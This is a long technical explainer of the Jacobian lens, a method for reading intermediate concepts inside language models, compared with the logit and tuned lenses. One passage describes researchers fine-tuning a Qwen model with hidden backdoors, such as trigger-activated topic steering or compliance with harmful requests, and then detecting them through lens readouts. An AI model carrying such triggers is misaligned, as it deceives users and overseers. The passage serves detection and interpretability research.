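V is the matrix whose columns are the two lens vectors, and its pseudoinverse, pinv(V), gives the coefficients of the combination of those vectors closest to h. In the example, the activation (0, 1) is 0 times A's vector plus 1 times B's, so c = (0, 1). Swapping the coefficients gives (1, 0), and the activation becomes (1, 2), which is A's lens vector.

The lens ranked A first before the swap, even though the coefficient of A was 0. The readout uses dot products, and B's vector has a large dot product with A's. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap and assigns the whole activation to B. A word may therefore rank near the top of a readout because its vector overlaps with another word's, and swapping it could then have very little effect.

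In the two-entry example, the two lens vectors span the whole space. In a real model, they span only a plane in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves everything perpendicular to that plane unchanged. The size of the swap's effect also depends on the activation, because the swap only exchanges coefficients that are already there. If both are zero, the swap does nothing, whereas steering adds the same amount regardless. Researchers can also multiply the change by a factor. Doubling it in the example gives (2, 3), which is 2 times A's vector minus 1 times B's, so the stronger version replaces B with A and also pushes B's coefficient below zero.

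The factor of 64.5 doesn't affect swaps or ablations either, because multiplying all the lens vectors by the same constant leaves the results unchanged. It does matter for steering, where the effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector.

Nanda expects errors in lens vectors to cause more problems in interventions than in readouts. If a lens vector points only roughly along the model's direction for a concept, ablating it removes only part of the concept. A researcher might compensate by pushing further in the negative direction, but that also pushes further along the erroneous part of the vector. A weak intervention result could therefore mean that the concept is unimportant or that the vector is inaccurate.

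### Choices in the recipe

The definition leaves several choices open. Gurnee and colleagues compared alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring how often a known intermediate appeared among the lens's top words and how much ablating that word's lens vector changed the model's output.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Where the derivative is taken | Second-to-last layer | Final layer |
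| Attention weights | Free to respond to the change | Frozen |
| Target positions | Same and later positions | Same position only, or later positions only |
| Averaging | Mean | Median, or a mean without outliers |

They describe the results as fairly consistent across these choices. Using the second-to-last layer with the mean was slightly better at finding intermediates. Including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier, possibly because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction. For Sonnet 4.5, "final" in the definition therefore means the second-to-last layer.

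With the attention weights frozen, a change can alter what information attention carries to later positions, but not how much each position attends to the others. The ablations had a somewhat larger effect when the weights were frozen. This is consistent with the problems attention weights caused for attribution patching, and suggests that their gradients may add mostly noise to the average.

The median was an option because the derivatives are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few texts or positions have far larger values than the rest. If a matrix entry is 1, 2 and 30 in three texts, its mean is 11 and its median is 2. The mean still worked well, so such outliers apparently don't dominate an average over many texts.

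In the same comparisons, versions restricted to the same position were only slightly better than applying the unembedding directly, and Nanda attributes the rest of the lens's advantage to later target positions. He notes, however, that Gurnee and colleagues found by inspection that the same-position version also gives better lists in earlier layers. Their score counts an intermediate as found if it appears at any layer, and most intermediates are still there in later layers, where the direct method works well. The score could therefore not reflect an improvement in earlier layers.

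With 10 texts, the lens already did better than the two main rival methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it only modestly. Ten texts provide a fairly large sample because each has 8,256 pairs of positions, although pairs from the same text are far from independent. Changing which positions were included, for example by leaving out those followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

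The matrix takes more texts to settle than the scores do. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the resources the method requires, measured this on GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters. The error fell with the square root of the number of texts, so ten times as many texts reduce it by a factor of about three. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about sixteen times as many texts to reach the same accuracy. More texts reduce only the sampling error, not the error from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear map.

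Another variant in the same analysis adds a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ. This mixes the Jacobian lens with a direct readout, since the identity matrix leaves the activation unchanged. On GPT-2 Medium, a few directions in J_ℓ were much stronger than the rest and favoured grammar and punctuation. The mixture gave these directions less weight and predicted the model's next token better than J_ℓ alone at every layer tested. However, next-token prediction is a narrow test for a method meant to find words even when the model may not be about to produce them, and the result comes from one small model.

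### The cost of fitting and reading

The full recipe needs one backward pass per entry of the residual stream for every text. With 4,000 entries and 1,000 texts, that is 4 million passes, which software usually runs in batches. Several people outside Anthropic have published their fitting times. Their reports include *Anthropic's J-Lens*, *JLence*, *jspace-lenses*, which offers a lens for a small DeepSeek model, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, for a Thinking Machines model with about 950 billion parameters.

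| Implementation | Parameters | Texts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic's J-Lens* | 355 million | 100 | One L4 graphics processor | 40 minutes |
| *jspace-lenses* | 1.3 billion | 40 | Apple M4 laptop | About 6 hours |
| *JLence* | 9 billion | A very small sample | Apple M3 Max | 20 minutes |
| *Inkling J-space lens* | 950 billion | 250 | 16 H200 graphics processors | 18.6 hours |

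These times aren't directly comparable, because the amount of text and the hardware differ. Still, a laptop is enough for a small model, while the largest took about 300 processor-hours. For 1,000 texts, GPT-2 Medium would take 6.7 hours. According to the documentation of Anthropic's own code, *jacobian-lens*, about 100 texts are enough for a usable result, and users can fit separate batches of text in parallel and merge the results. The Inkling lens combines two halves fitted to different texts. Compared layer by layer, the halves had a median similarity of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

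*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute by replacing the separate passes for each entry with a few passes from random combinations of entries. The researcher draws a random vector r and runs one backward pass from the dot product of r with the final vector, which gives g = Jᵀr. The matrix r gᵀ is a very rough estimate of J, but the errors average out as the number of random vectors grows.

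The two-entry example shows the cancellation. With r = (1, 1), the backward pass gives g = (1, 3), and both rows of the estimated matrix are (1, 3). With r = (1, −1), it gives g = (1, 1), and the rows are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Neither estimate is close to J, but their average, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), is exactly J. Two vectors are enough here because they are perpendicular. Random vectors in a large space would leave some error. A separate collection, also named *jspace-lenses*, used 32 random combinations for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 3,584 entries, less than a hundredth of the usual number of passes per text.

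If only a few words are of interest, the full matrix isn't needed. Starting the backward pass from a word's row of the unembedding matrix gives its lens vector in one pass per text. *JLence* uses this method for interventions. To read a single activation h, it estimates J_ℓh by moving the model's activations slightly forwards and backwards along h and measuring the difference in the output. For most models the error was between 0.5% and 2%. On Gemma 2 9B, the error grew from 0.5% to 33% as the step shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, although smaller steps should in theory be more accurate. The differences had become too small for the computer's number format.

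After fitting, reading an activation takes only two matrix multiplications, and the larger is usually the one by the unembedding matrix. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, reading one layer against the full vocabulary at every token adds 17% to GPT-2 Medium's computation. Reading all 24 layers takes about four times as much computation as running the model. A monitor that looks only for 1,000 chosen words can use their lens vectors directly, which adds less than 2% for five layers. Such a monitor should use the raw dot products, because softmax makes the probabilities of the chosen words add up to 1. With a list of violent words, at least one would get a substantial probability even if the user had only asked about the weather.

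## Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The Jacobian lens has two older rivals, and all three have the same form. Each applies a fixed map to the activation h at layer ℓ and then the model's own normalisation and unembedding. They differ in the map:

| Lens | Vector passed to the unembedding | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | No fitting; the matrix is the identity |
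| Tuned lens | A_ℓ h + b_ℓ | Training to match the model's output |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h | Averaged gradients |

### The identity and a trained map

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing. On the Gemma spider prompt from *J-Space*, the logit lens's top words in the lower layers included "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens's top words included "spiders" from layer 21.

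The logit lens uses the identity map, which assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix, while earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation. Nanda finds it surprising that the logit lens works as well as it does. He tentatively suggests that many parts of the network need to use the same direction for a concept, and that the direction of the output word is a natural one for training to converge on.

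Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) because the logit lens was often unreliable. The tuned lens learns an affine map for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's output probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two match. If the model is certain of "8" and the lens gives it a probability of 0.25, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens.

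### A fitted slope and a derivative

A trained map and an averaged gradient can differ even when the network is perfectly linear. Let h be one entry of an activation and y one entry of the final vector, with

y = h + c

where c is everything else that reaches y, such as information that attention brings in from other positions. Suppose that h has a variance of 1, and that h and c tend to be large in the same texts, with a covariance of 0.8. The slope of the best linear prediction of y from h is:

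Cov(y, h) / Var(h) = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8

The derivative of y with respect to h is 1 in every text, so the average derivative is also 1.

Both numbers are correct. In texts where h is one unit above its mean, y is on average 1.8 above its own. But if a researcher raises h by one unit within a text, c doesn't change and y rises by 1. The extra 0.8 in the fitted slope comes from c's correlation with h, so more data would not remove it. The fitted slope is still the better predictor of y. If c also has a variance of 1, predicting y with a slope of 1.8 leaves an error variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for a slope of 1.

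The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but training also rewards it for using anything that correlates with the output. For example, suppose a prompt asks for the colour of a planet that it describes but doesn't name. Once an activation encodes that the question asks for a colour, it helps predict that the output will be a colour word, even if the model hasn't yet identified the planet. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 such a prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects what kind of token the answer will be and shows the most likely token of that kind. If so, its early "red" could be little more than a good guess, and it doesn't show that the model had the answer by layer 38.

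The same researchers saw this problem in their template lens, another method that relies on correlation. The lens, built for words of several tokens, averages the activations just before a word appears and adjusts the result for how activations usually vary. It uses no gradients, and its readouts also sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers.

Nanda's second reason for the difference is that a tiny change to an activation leaves the later nonlinear steps almost as they were, so it doesn't set off the further processing that normally follows when a model represents basketball. A regression includes the results of that processing. This argument holds for a gradient on one text but is less certain for an average over many texts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem by Charles Stein, which implies that the averaged Jacobian exactly equals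 the least-squares slope, however nonlinear the network is, if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the output depends only on those activations.

For example, suppose a later step outputs 0 when h is below zero and 1 when h is above, with a very short, steep ramp between. The slope is zero for almost every text, as Nanda's argument requires, but very large for the few texts that fall on the ramp. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the fitted slope are both about 0.40. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so nonlinearity may still explain part of the difference.

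The theorem also requires the output to depend only on h, which is not the case in the example with c. The average derivative there is 1 and the fitted slope is 1.8, even if h and c are both Gaussian. In a transformer, the output also depends on the activations at other positions, so the averaged Jacobian is not simply another way to compute the best linear predictor.

### Recovering known intermediates

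Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew in advance which intermediate concept the model should work out, and they picked one token position at which to look for it. The concept had to be a single token that did not appear in the prompt and was not the predicted output.

Their measure, pass@k, is the share of intermediates that appear among a lens's top k words at any layer. If the best ranks of four intermediates are 1, 3, 8 and 40, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@5 is 0.5 and pass@10 is 0.75. They plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. The Jacobian lens had the highest score on every set:

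| Prompt set | Intermediate to find | Margin over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The unnamed link between two facts | Modest |
| Association | A concept that a passage evokes without naming | Modest |
| Multilingual | An English word behind a prompt in another language | Substantial |
| Order of operations | A partial result in a calculation | Substantial |
| Poetry | A rhyme word planned for the next line | Substantial |
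| Typo | The correct form of a misspelled word | Substantial |

The modest margin on multihop prompts is consistent with the planet example, where the logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" only below layer 58. Finding "Mars" in an earlier layer does not raise the pass@k score. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens, where it works, captures much of the same content, and they call it "a very useful tool".

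The researchers are less positive about the tuned lens, which in their experience added nothing useful to the other two methods. It came last on all six sets and found almost nothing on association and poetry. Low scores were to be expected, though. In those two sets, the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information. In all six, the researchers excluded intermediates that matched the predicted output, which is what the tuned lens is trained to show. The scores are good evidence that it is the wrong tool for finding intermediates, but they don't show that it is bad at predicting the output.

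### Ablation and swaps with each lens

Each lens also assigns a direction to each word, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses by ablating each one's direction for the intermediate word. They measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multihop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

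This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a large change in the output could come from general disruption. Ablating one word's vector can also lower the scores of related words, as in the two-entry example.

Successful coordinate swaps are harder to explain by general disruption, which is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one intermediate for another and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that the new intermediate implied. In models of three sizes, swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the logit or tuned lens's vectors.

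The logit lens is of some use for intervention if removing its directions changes the output half as much as removing the Jacobian lens's directions. Barez and colleagues' claim that the logit lens and the tuned lens are mainly for decoding and largely of no use for intervention would then be too strong, at least for the logit lens. When a concept can be read out directly in the upper layers, the readout direction probably overlaps with the direction the model uses there.

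### Agreement from layer to layer

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. They measured how closely the vectors for the same word aligned (their cosine similarity) and how often two lenses had the same top word:

| Layers of Sonnet 4.5 | Word vectors | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lens at about 0.9; Jacobian lens nearly perpendicular to both | Almost no agreement |
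| About 38–58 | Jacobian and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | Still very different |
| About 62–92 | – | Jacobian and logit lens converge; tuned lens stays apart |
| Last few | Close to 1 for all pairs | All three show the next token |

In the first band none of the lenses gives meaningful lists. The logit and tuned lenses disagree there even though their vectors nearly coincide, because the cosine covers the matrix A_ℓ but not the constant b_ℓ. When the researchers removed the constant, the divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero. In these layers, then, the tuned lens makes better predictions than the logit lens only because it adds the same vector to every activation. That vector can capture which tokens are common in general, but it contains no information about a particular prompt.

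The Jacobian lens's main advantage is in the second band, where it often shows intermediates that the logit lens does not. From about layer 62 onwards, the logit lens produces an increasingly similar list without requiring any gradients.

### Predicting the next token

When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens matched the model's own next-token probabilities, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", because the lens isn't meant to predict the output.

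The linear example partly supports them, since the slope of 1 predicted less accurately but gave the true effect of changing h. The Jacobian lens also averages over later target positions, so a word that the model may use ten tokens later can displace the one that comes next. If "Mars" tops the list when the next token is "red", the prediction score drops even though the reading is useful.

However, a lens that listed random words would also predict the next token badly. A low score therefore counts against a lens unless other tests show that its list contains something better. The recovery and swap tests show this for the middle layers, but the Jacobian lens's lists in the first third of the network are mostly noise, so its low scores there count against it.

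Even in other layers, part of the lens's shortfall in prediction may be a defect. In the GPT-2 Medium tests from *Anthropic's J-Lens*, predictions improved when the directions that favoured grammar and punctuation had less weight, and those directions are not unspoken steps in the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues are right that prediction is the wrong goal for this lens, but its prediction errors may not all be informative.

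### Comparisons by other researchers

Gurnee and colleagues chose the prompts for all these tests of intermediates, and they picked the six they show in detail to illustrate where the other methods fail. The Gemma spider example comes from outside Anthropic, but it is a single prompt, which its author also chose.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with new prompts they wrote to suit its abilities. They included the logit lens as a baseline and measured the rank of the intermediate and the effect of swapping it. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Association scores were low, though Nanda counts this as a success because related words ranked well and the scoring accepted only one answer. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On the multihop prompts, swapping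 the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the final answer directly worked better, so those prompts could not show that the lens had found a separate intermediate step.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on a different problem, with no intermediates to find. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, such as steering answers towards a chosen topic. They then extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's weights and translated these into words with each lens. A lens did well if a word for the hidden behaviour ranked near the top. They chose both the backdoors and the target words, and did not test the tuned lens.

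Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the target's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after all the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. When used to translate differences in activations instead of weights, it helped with backdoors that produced a fixed reply or a set topic, but not with one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

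A refined version, the J++-lens, outperformed the logit lens on the weight differences in all 12 settings. It sorts activations into eight groups, averages the gradients within each group, and combines the averages using weights fitted to tasks with known intermediates. It also changes how gradients pass through the network to reduce noise. Its results suggest that the original lens's mixed record comes partly from how it averages gradients and partly from using gradients at all.

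## What averaging over contexts keeps and cancels

Suppose a small step along some direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 0, so the word's lens vector has no component along that direction, and an averaged Jacobian gives the same result as for a direction that never affects the word. The mean of the squared effects, however, is 1, the same as for a direction that raises the score by 1 in every text. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes that one can predict the sign of an effect accurately in every example even when the average effect is near zero.

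*U-Space* (2026) notes that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes general structure with the particular context. Averaging over prompts is meant to cancel the context-specific part. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the aim as isolating a general disposition to verbalise a token. Whether averaging achieves this depends on which effects cancel and what the surviving ones have in common.

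### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive. Take a step of length 1 along a direction v, in a context c (a text and a position in it). Let K(c,τ) be the Jacobian from the activation there to the final vector τ tokens later, where τ is the lag. The response K(c,τ)v is the resulting change in the final vector. Three quantities describe the responses:

- Magnitude, a: the average length of the response over all contexts and lags.
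- Lag coherence, ρ_τ: average the responses over lags within each context, take the average length of the results, and divide by a.
- Context coherence, ρ_c: take the length of the average over all contexts and lags, and divide by the average length from the previous step.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because an average of several vectors is never longer than the vectors' average length. When the three are multiplied, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

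ρ_c × ρ_τ × a = length of Jv

where J is the averaged Jacobian. A matrix's leading singular value is the greatest length it gives to any vector of length 1, so for J it equals the maximum of this product over all directions. The next singular value is the maximum among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

As an example, let the responses be single numbers, for two contexts and two lags:

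| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Context 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The magnitude is (4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The averages over lags have sizes 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 1, which matches the overall average.

A document's topic should have high lag coherence because it affects all later words in a similar way, whereas a word's grammatical class has low lag coherence because its effects change from one token to the next. To illustrate context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues use a text containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process everything else differently.

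The product formula holds for any collection of matrices, so it isn't evidence about language models. A direction may be weak in the average because its effects are small, or because they vary across tokens or across texts, and the formula separates these reasons.

The same analysis shows how these directions relate to words. The averaged Jacobian turns each of its leading input directions v_i into an output direction u_i and multiplies its length by the singular value σ_i. If w is a word's row of the unembedding matrix, the word's lens vector is

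σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + …

An input direction therefore contributes more to a lens vector if its effects are strong and coherent, and if its output direction resembles the word's row. The formula does not require a coherent direction to represent a concept. On GPT-2 Medium, the strongest directions favoured grammar and punctuation, as expected if grammar affects the output similarly in most texts.

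Ostrow and colleagues also derive a limit on how much context-specific material can remain after averaging. They split each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to one. Let η measure how much the specific parts from two contexts overlap, where 0 means no overlap. After averaging, the specific part is at most √η times the size of the shared part, or a fifth of its size if η is 0.04. This result assumes that the specific parts are typically no larger than the shared part before averaging, which may not hold in a language model.

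Averaging can also remove differences in strength between directions, even when no signs change. Suppose one text's Jacobian multiplies one direction by 4 and another by 1, and a second text's does the reverse. Each Jacobian has a clear strongest direction, but their average multiplies both directions by 2.5. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, using texts that ranged from Wikipedia articles in six languages to recipes, contracts and code. When they plotted the matrices by their 100 largest singular values, the mean differed visibly from the individual matrices. These Jacobians measured only the effect of the middle of each model on its last block one token later, so they don't show how effects at longer lags combine.

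### Coherence and variance

A direction can dominate the averaged Jacobian even if activations hardly vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example involving two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂. A step along e₁ changes the output identically in every context and at every lag. A step along e₂ has an equally large effect, but its sign flips with each successive lag, and the pattern is reversed in half of the contexts. Averaging preserves the effect of e₁ and cancels that of e₂, so every nonzero lens vector points along e₁.

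If activations have variance β along e₁ and 1 along e₂, the share of the variance along e₁ is β/(1 + β), or about 1% when β is 0.01. Swapping the two variances raises the share to 99% without changing any Jacobian. The strength of a direction in the lens therefore does not indicate how much of the activation variance it accounts for. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that J-space holds only a small part of the variance.

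In the same example, when β is small, almost all the variation in the activations is along e₂. That variation affects the output in every context, but a researcher using the lens would see none of it.

### Tests with known hidden states

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues needed a task in which they could set the coherences. They used a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying state an observer can infer only from the symbols it produces. The model had three independent states, each moving around a ring of positions like the hand of a clock. At each step, a state followed its usual motion with a set probability, called its persistence, and otherwise jumped to a random position. About one token in five revealed where the states were, and the rest were blank. Predicting the next token therefore required remembering the last revealed positions and working out how the states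 had probably moved since.

A Bayes filter does this optimally, updating the probability of each position after every token. Ostrow and colleagues derived the filter's averaged Jacobian exactly. They also trained small two-layer transformers on the same task, with eight random starting points per version, and checked whether the leading directions of the lens matched the hidden states in the predicted order.

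| What differed between the three states | Predicted values | Order in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Movement per step: half a turn, a quarter turn, none | Lag coherence 0.24, 0.35, 1 | As predicted in every run at the first layer tested and all but one at the second |
| How often a key reverses a token's meaning: 50%, 12.5%, never | Context coherence 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, with more noise |

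Movement lowers lag coherence. For example, a state that makes half a turn around the ring at every step is on opposite sides at successive tokens. Learning its current position raises the probability of one side for the next token and of the other side for the token after that, so the effects largely cancel.

For the third test, Ostrow and colleagues added a key to each token. If a token's key was −1 and the very next token revealed a state, the revealed value was the opposite of the true one. With a reversal rate of 12.5%, the average effect is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 of the full effect. At 50% it is 0, as in the example at the start of this section. The state then disappears from the Bayes filter's averaged Jacobian, even though the filter uses the revealed value whichever way the key is set.

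The transformers differed from the filter here. Their context coherence was much higher than the predicted 0 for the state that the key reversed half the time, and lower than predicted for the other two states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context. If large models do the same, averaging will cancel less than the ideal-filter theory implies. But this was the noisiest of the three tests, and some of the lens's directions matched the key itself, or whether a token revealed anything, instead of a hidden state.

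The theory also predicts how persistence trades off against movement. Suppose one state makes a quarter turn at each step and has a persistence of 0.95, while another stays still. According to the formula, the stationary state ranks higher in the lens once its persistence exceeds about 0.65, even though at that level it is much more likely than the turning state to jump to a random position. The measured persistence values at which the ranking switches matched the formula for the Bayes filter and differed from it by up to about 0.07 in 220 trained transformers.

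A modified average can keep effects that alternate from token to token. Ostrow and colleagues propose frequency-tuned lenses, which multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. At ω = 0 this is the ordinary average. At ω = π the multiplier alternates between −1 and 1, so responses of −1, 1, −1 and 1 at four successive lags average to 1 instead of 0. In the ring task, tuning ω to a state's speed made that state more prominent, although the published results come from a single training run. These lenses might reveal fast-changing information such as syntax, but they wouldn't recover effects that reverse from text to text, because they still average over contexts in the usual way.

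### Shared effects in language models

Steering experiments provide the best evidence outside toy tasks that averaging preserves something useful. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers added lens vectors to activations about halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They steered towards 300 words and ranked 1,500 candidates each time. In 18 of the models, the intended word came first for 92% to 100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% nearer the output. The overlap between lens vectors also predicted how steering towards one word would change the probabilities of the others. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words.

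These results would be hard to explain if averaging left only noise, but they don't show how much it removed. Other work suggests it could remove a lot. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how steps along a direction changed the total probability of words associated with a concept, using 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The direction that most raised this probability varied substantially between contexts, and a direction that promoted a concept in one context could suppress it in another. The output was also sensitive to only a few directions at a time (the median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model), and these directions also varied with the context.

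The two findings are compatible. Suppose a word's gradient is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another. The gradients point in very different directions, but moving along their average, (1, 0), raises the word's score in both contexts. Steering along the average can therefore work reliably even though it captures only a small part of either gradient.

Part of the variation that Shafran and Geva found also comes from the softmax, which the averaged Jacobian leaves out because it stops at the final vector. They measured probabilities, and the derivative of a word's probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001. These differences don't affect the averaged Jacobian, so Shafran and Geva's results don't measure how much cancels in a lens vector.

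*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested what is lost by keeping only the 1,536 strongest of the 2,304 input directions of Gemma 2 2B's averaged Jacobian and discarding the "quiet" third. Probes limited to a few entries evidently didn't need the quiet directions, since they did better with the reduced activations than with the originals on a set of 36 classification tasks, and about as well or slightly better on a broader set of 113.

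The model needed the quiet directions for some of its next-token prediction. Replacing the activation with zeros made prediction much worse, and restoring only the strong directions recovered 95% of that loss at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues warn that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts, since its average effect can be small because larger effects cancel. The average can also be small because the effects are weak everywhere, though they add up when activations are large. This test can't distinguish the two explanations.

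### Which positions contribute most

An average over positions can also lose information by mixing a few strong effects with many weak ones. Yan and colleagues examined this by measuring the Jacobian energy of each pair of positions:

E(t,t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

This is the squared size of the Jacobian from source position t to target position t′. Squaring removes the sign, so the measure shows where sensitivity is high but not whether the effects have the same sign.

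In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs held most of the energy, and the concentration increased in later layers. Many of the strong pairs lay on or near the diagonal, where source and target are the same token or close together. Most of the others involved a few influential positions, either sources that affected many later tokens or targets that many earlier tokens affected. Yan and colleagues associate the diagonal with predicting the next few tokens and the influential positions with concepts.

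They then built lenses from only the strongest pairs, using 200 WikiText examples, and tested them on Gurnee and colleagues' six sets of prompts with known intermediates. For each prompt they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate was among the lens's top ten words:

| Pairs used | Average over six sets | Multilingual | Order of operations | Multihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
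| All | 18.71 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 16.58 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 16.35 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 15.78 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 13.26 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 13.28 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 16.75 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the average by 18%, with gains on every set except multihop. Keeping only 1% removed too much. These figures come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress. Their count also rises whenever the word appears in more places, whether or not the model is using the concept there. They did not test the filtered lenses with interventions.

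Filtering more likely helps by reducing noise from the many weak pairs, as Yan and colleagues suggest, than by preventing cancellation. A strong effect that reverses from text to text has high energy in each one, so it passes the filter and still cancels.

### Effects at the same position

Yan and colleagues' results complicate the theory of coherence. Ostrow and colleagues start their average at lag 1, the next token, but the Jacobian lens also includes lag 0, the diagonal, where source and target are the same position. Yan and colleagues found much of the energy there, especially in later layers.

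Including lag 0 doesn't affect the product formula, since the algebra is the same for any set of lags, but it does change the values of the factors. Suppose a direction's response is 10 at lag 0 and then 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the next four lags. The responses from lag 1 onwards cancel, so lag coherence over those lags is 0. Including lag 0 raises it to 10/14, or about 0.71. A direction can therefore be prominent in the actual lens without any lasting effect on later tokens, which weakens the claim that the lens favours slowly changing information.

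Lag 0 also raises context coherence through the residual stream's direct path, which has little to do with what the model has learned. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the Jacobian at lag 0 is the identity matrix plus a learned part. The identity is the same in every text, so averaging doesn't cancel it, although the learned part may offset it. Near the output, where few layers remain, much of the agreement between contexts may come from the identity.

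The last row of the table above is the closest test of the lens that Ostrow and colleagues analysed, since it leaves out lag 0. It scored 80% as high as the full lens on average, doing slightly better on multihop prompts but only about half as well on order of operations. Removing the diagonal weakened both next-token prediction and the concepts, although Yan and colleagues had expected it to weaken only next-token prediction. The theory thus describes a lens that still finds many intermediates but differs noticeably from the published method.

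The lens restricted to the same position scored 91% as high as the full lens. This seems to conflict with Nanda's view that later targets account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. But Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in this comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 91% the logit lens, which uses no gradients, would achieve.

### Averages that avoid cancellation

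Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents cancellation altogether. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, do this in order to measure how different two images look to a person. They take the Jacobian J from an early activation in an image network to its final output and compute

M = average of JᵀJ

For a small change δ, the number δᵀMδ is the average squared size of the change in the output. If a direction has an effect of 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half, its value is 1, the same as if the effect were always 1.

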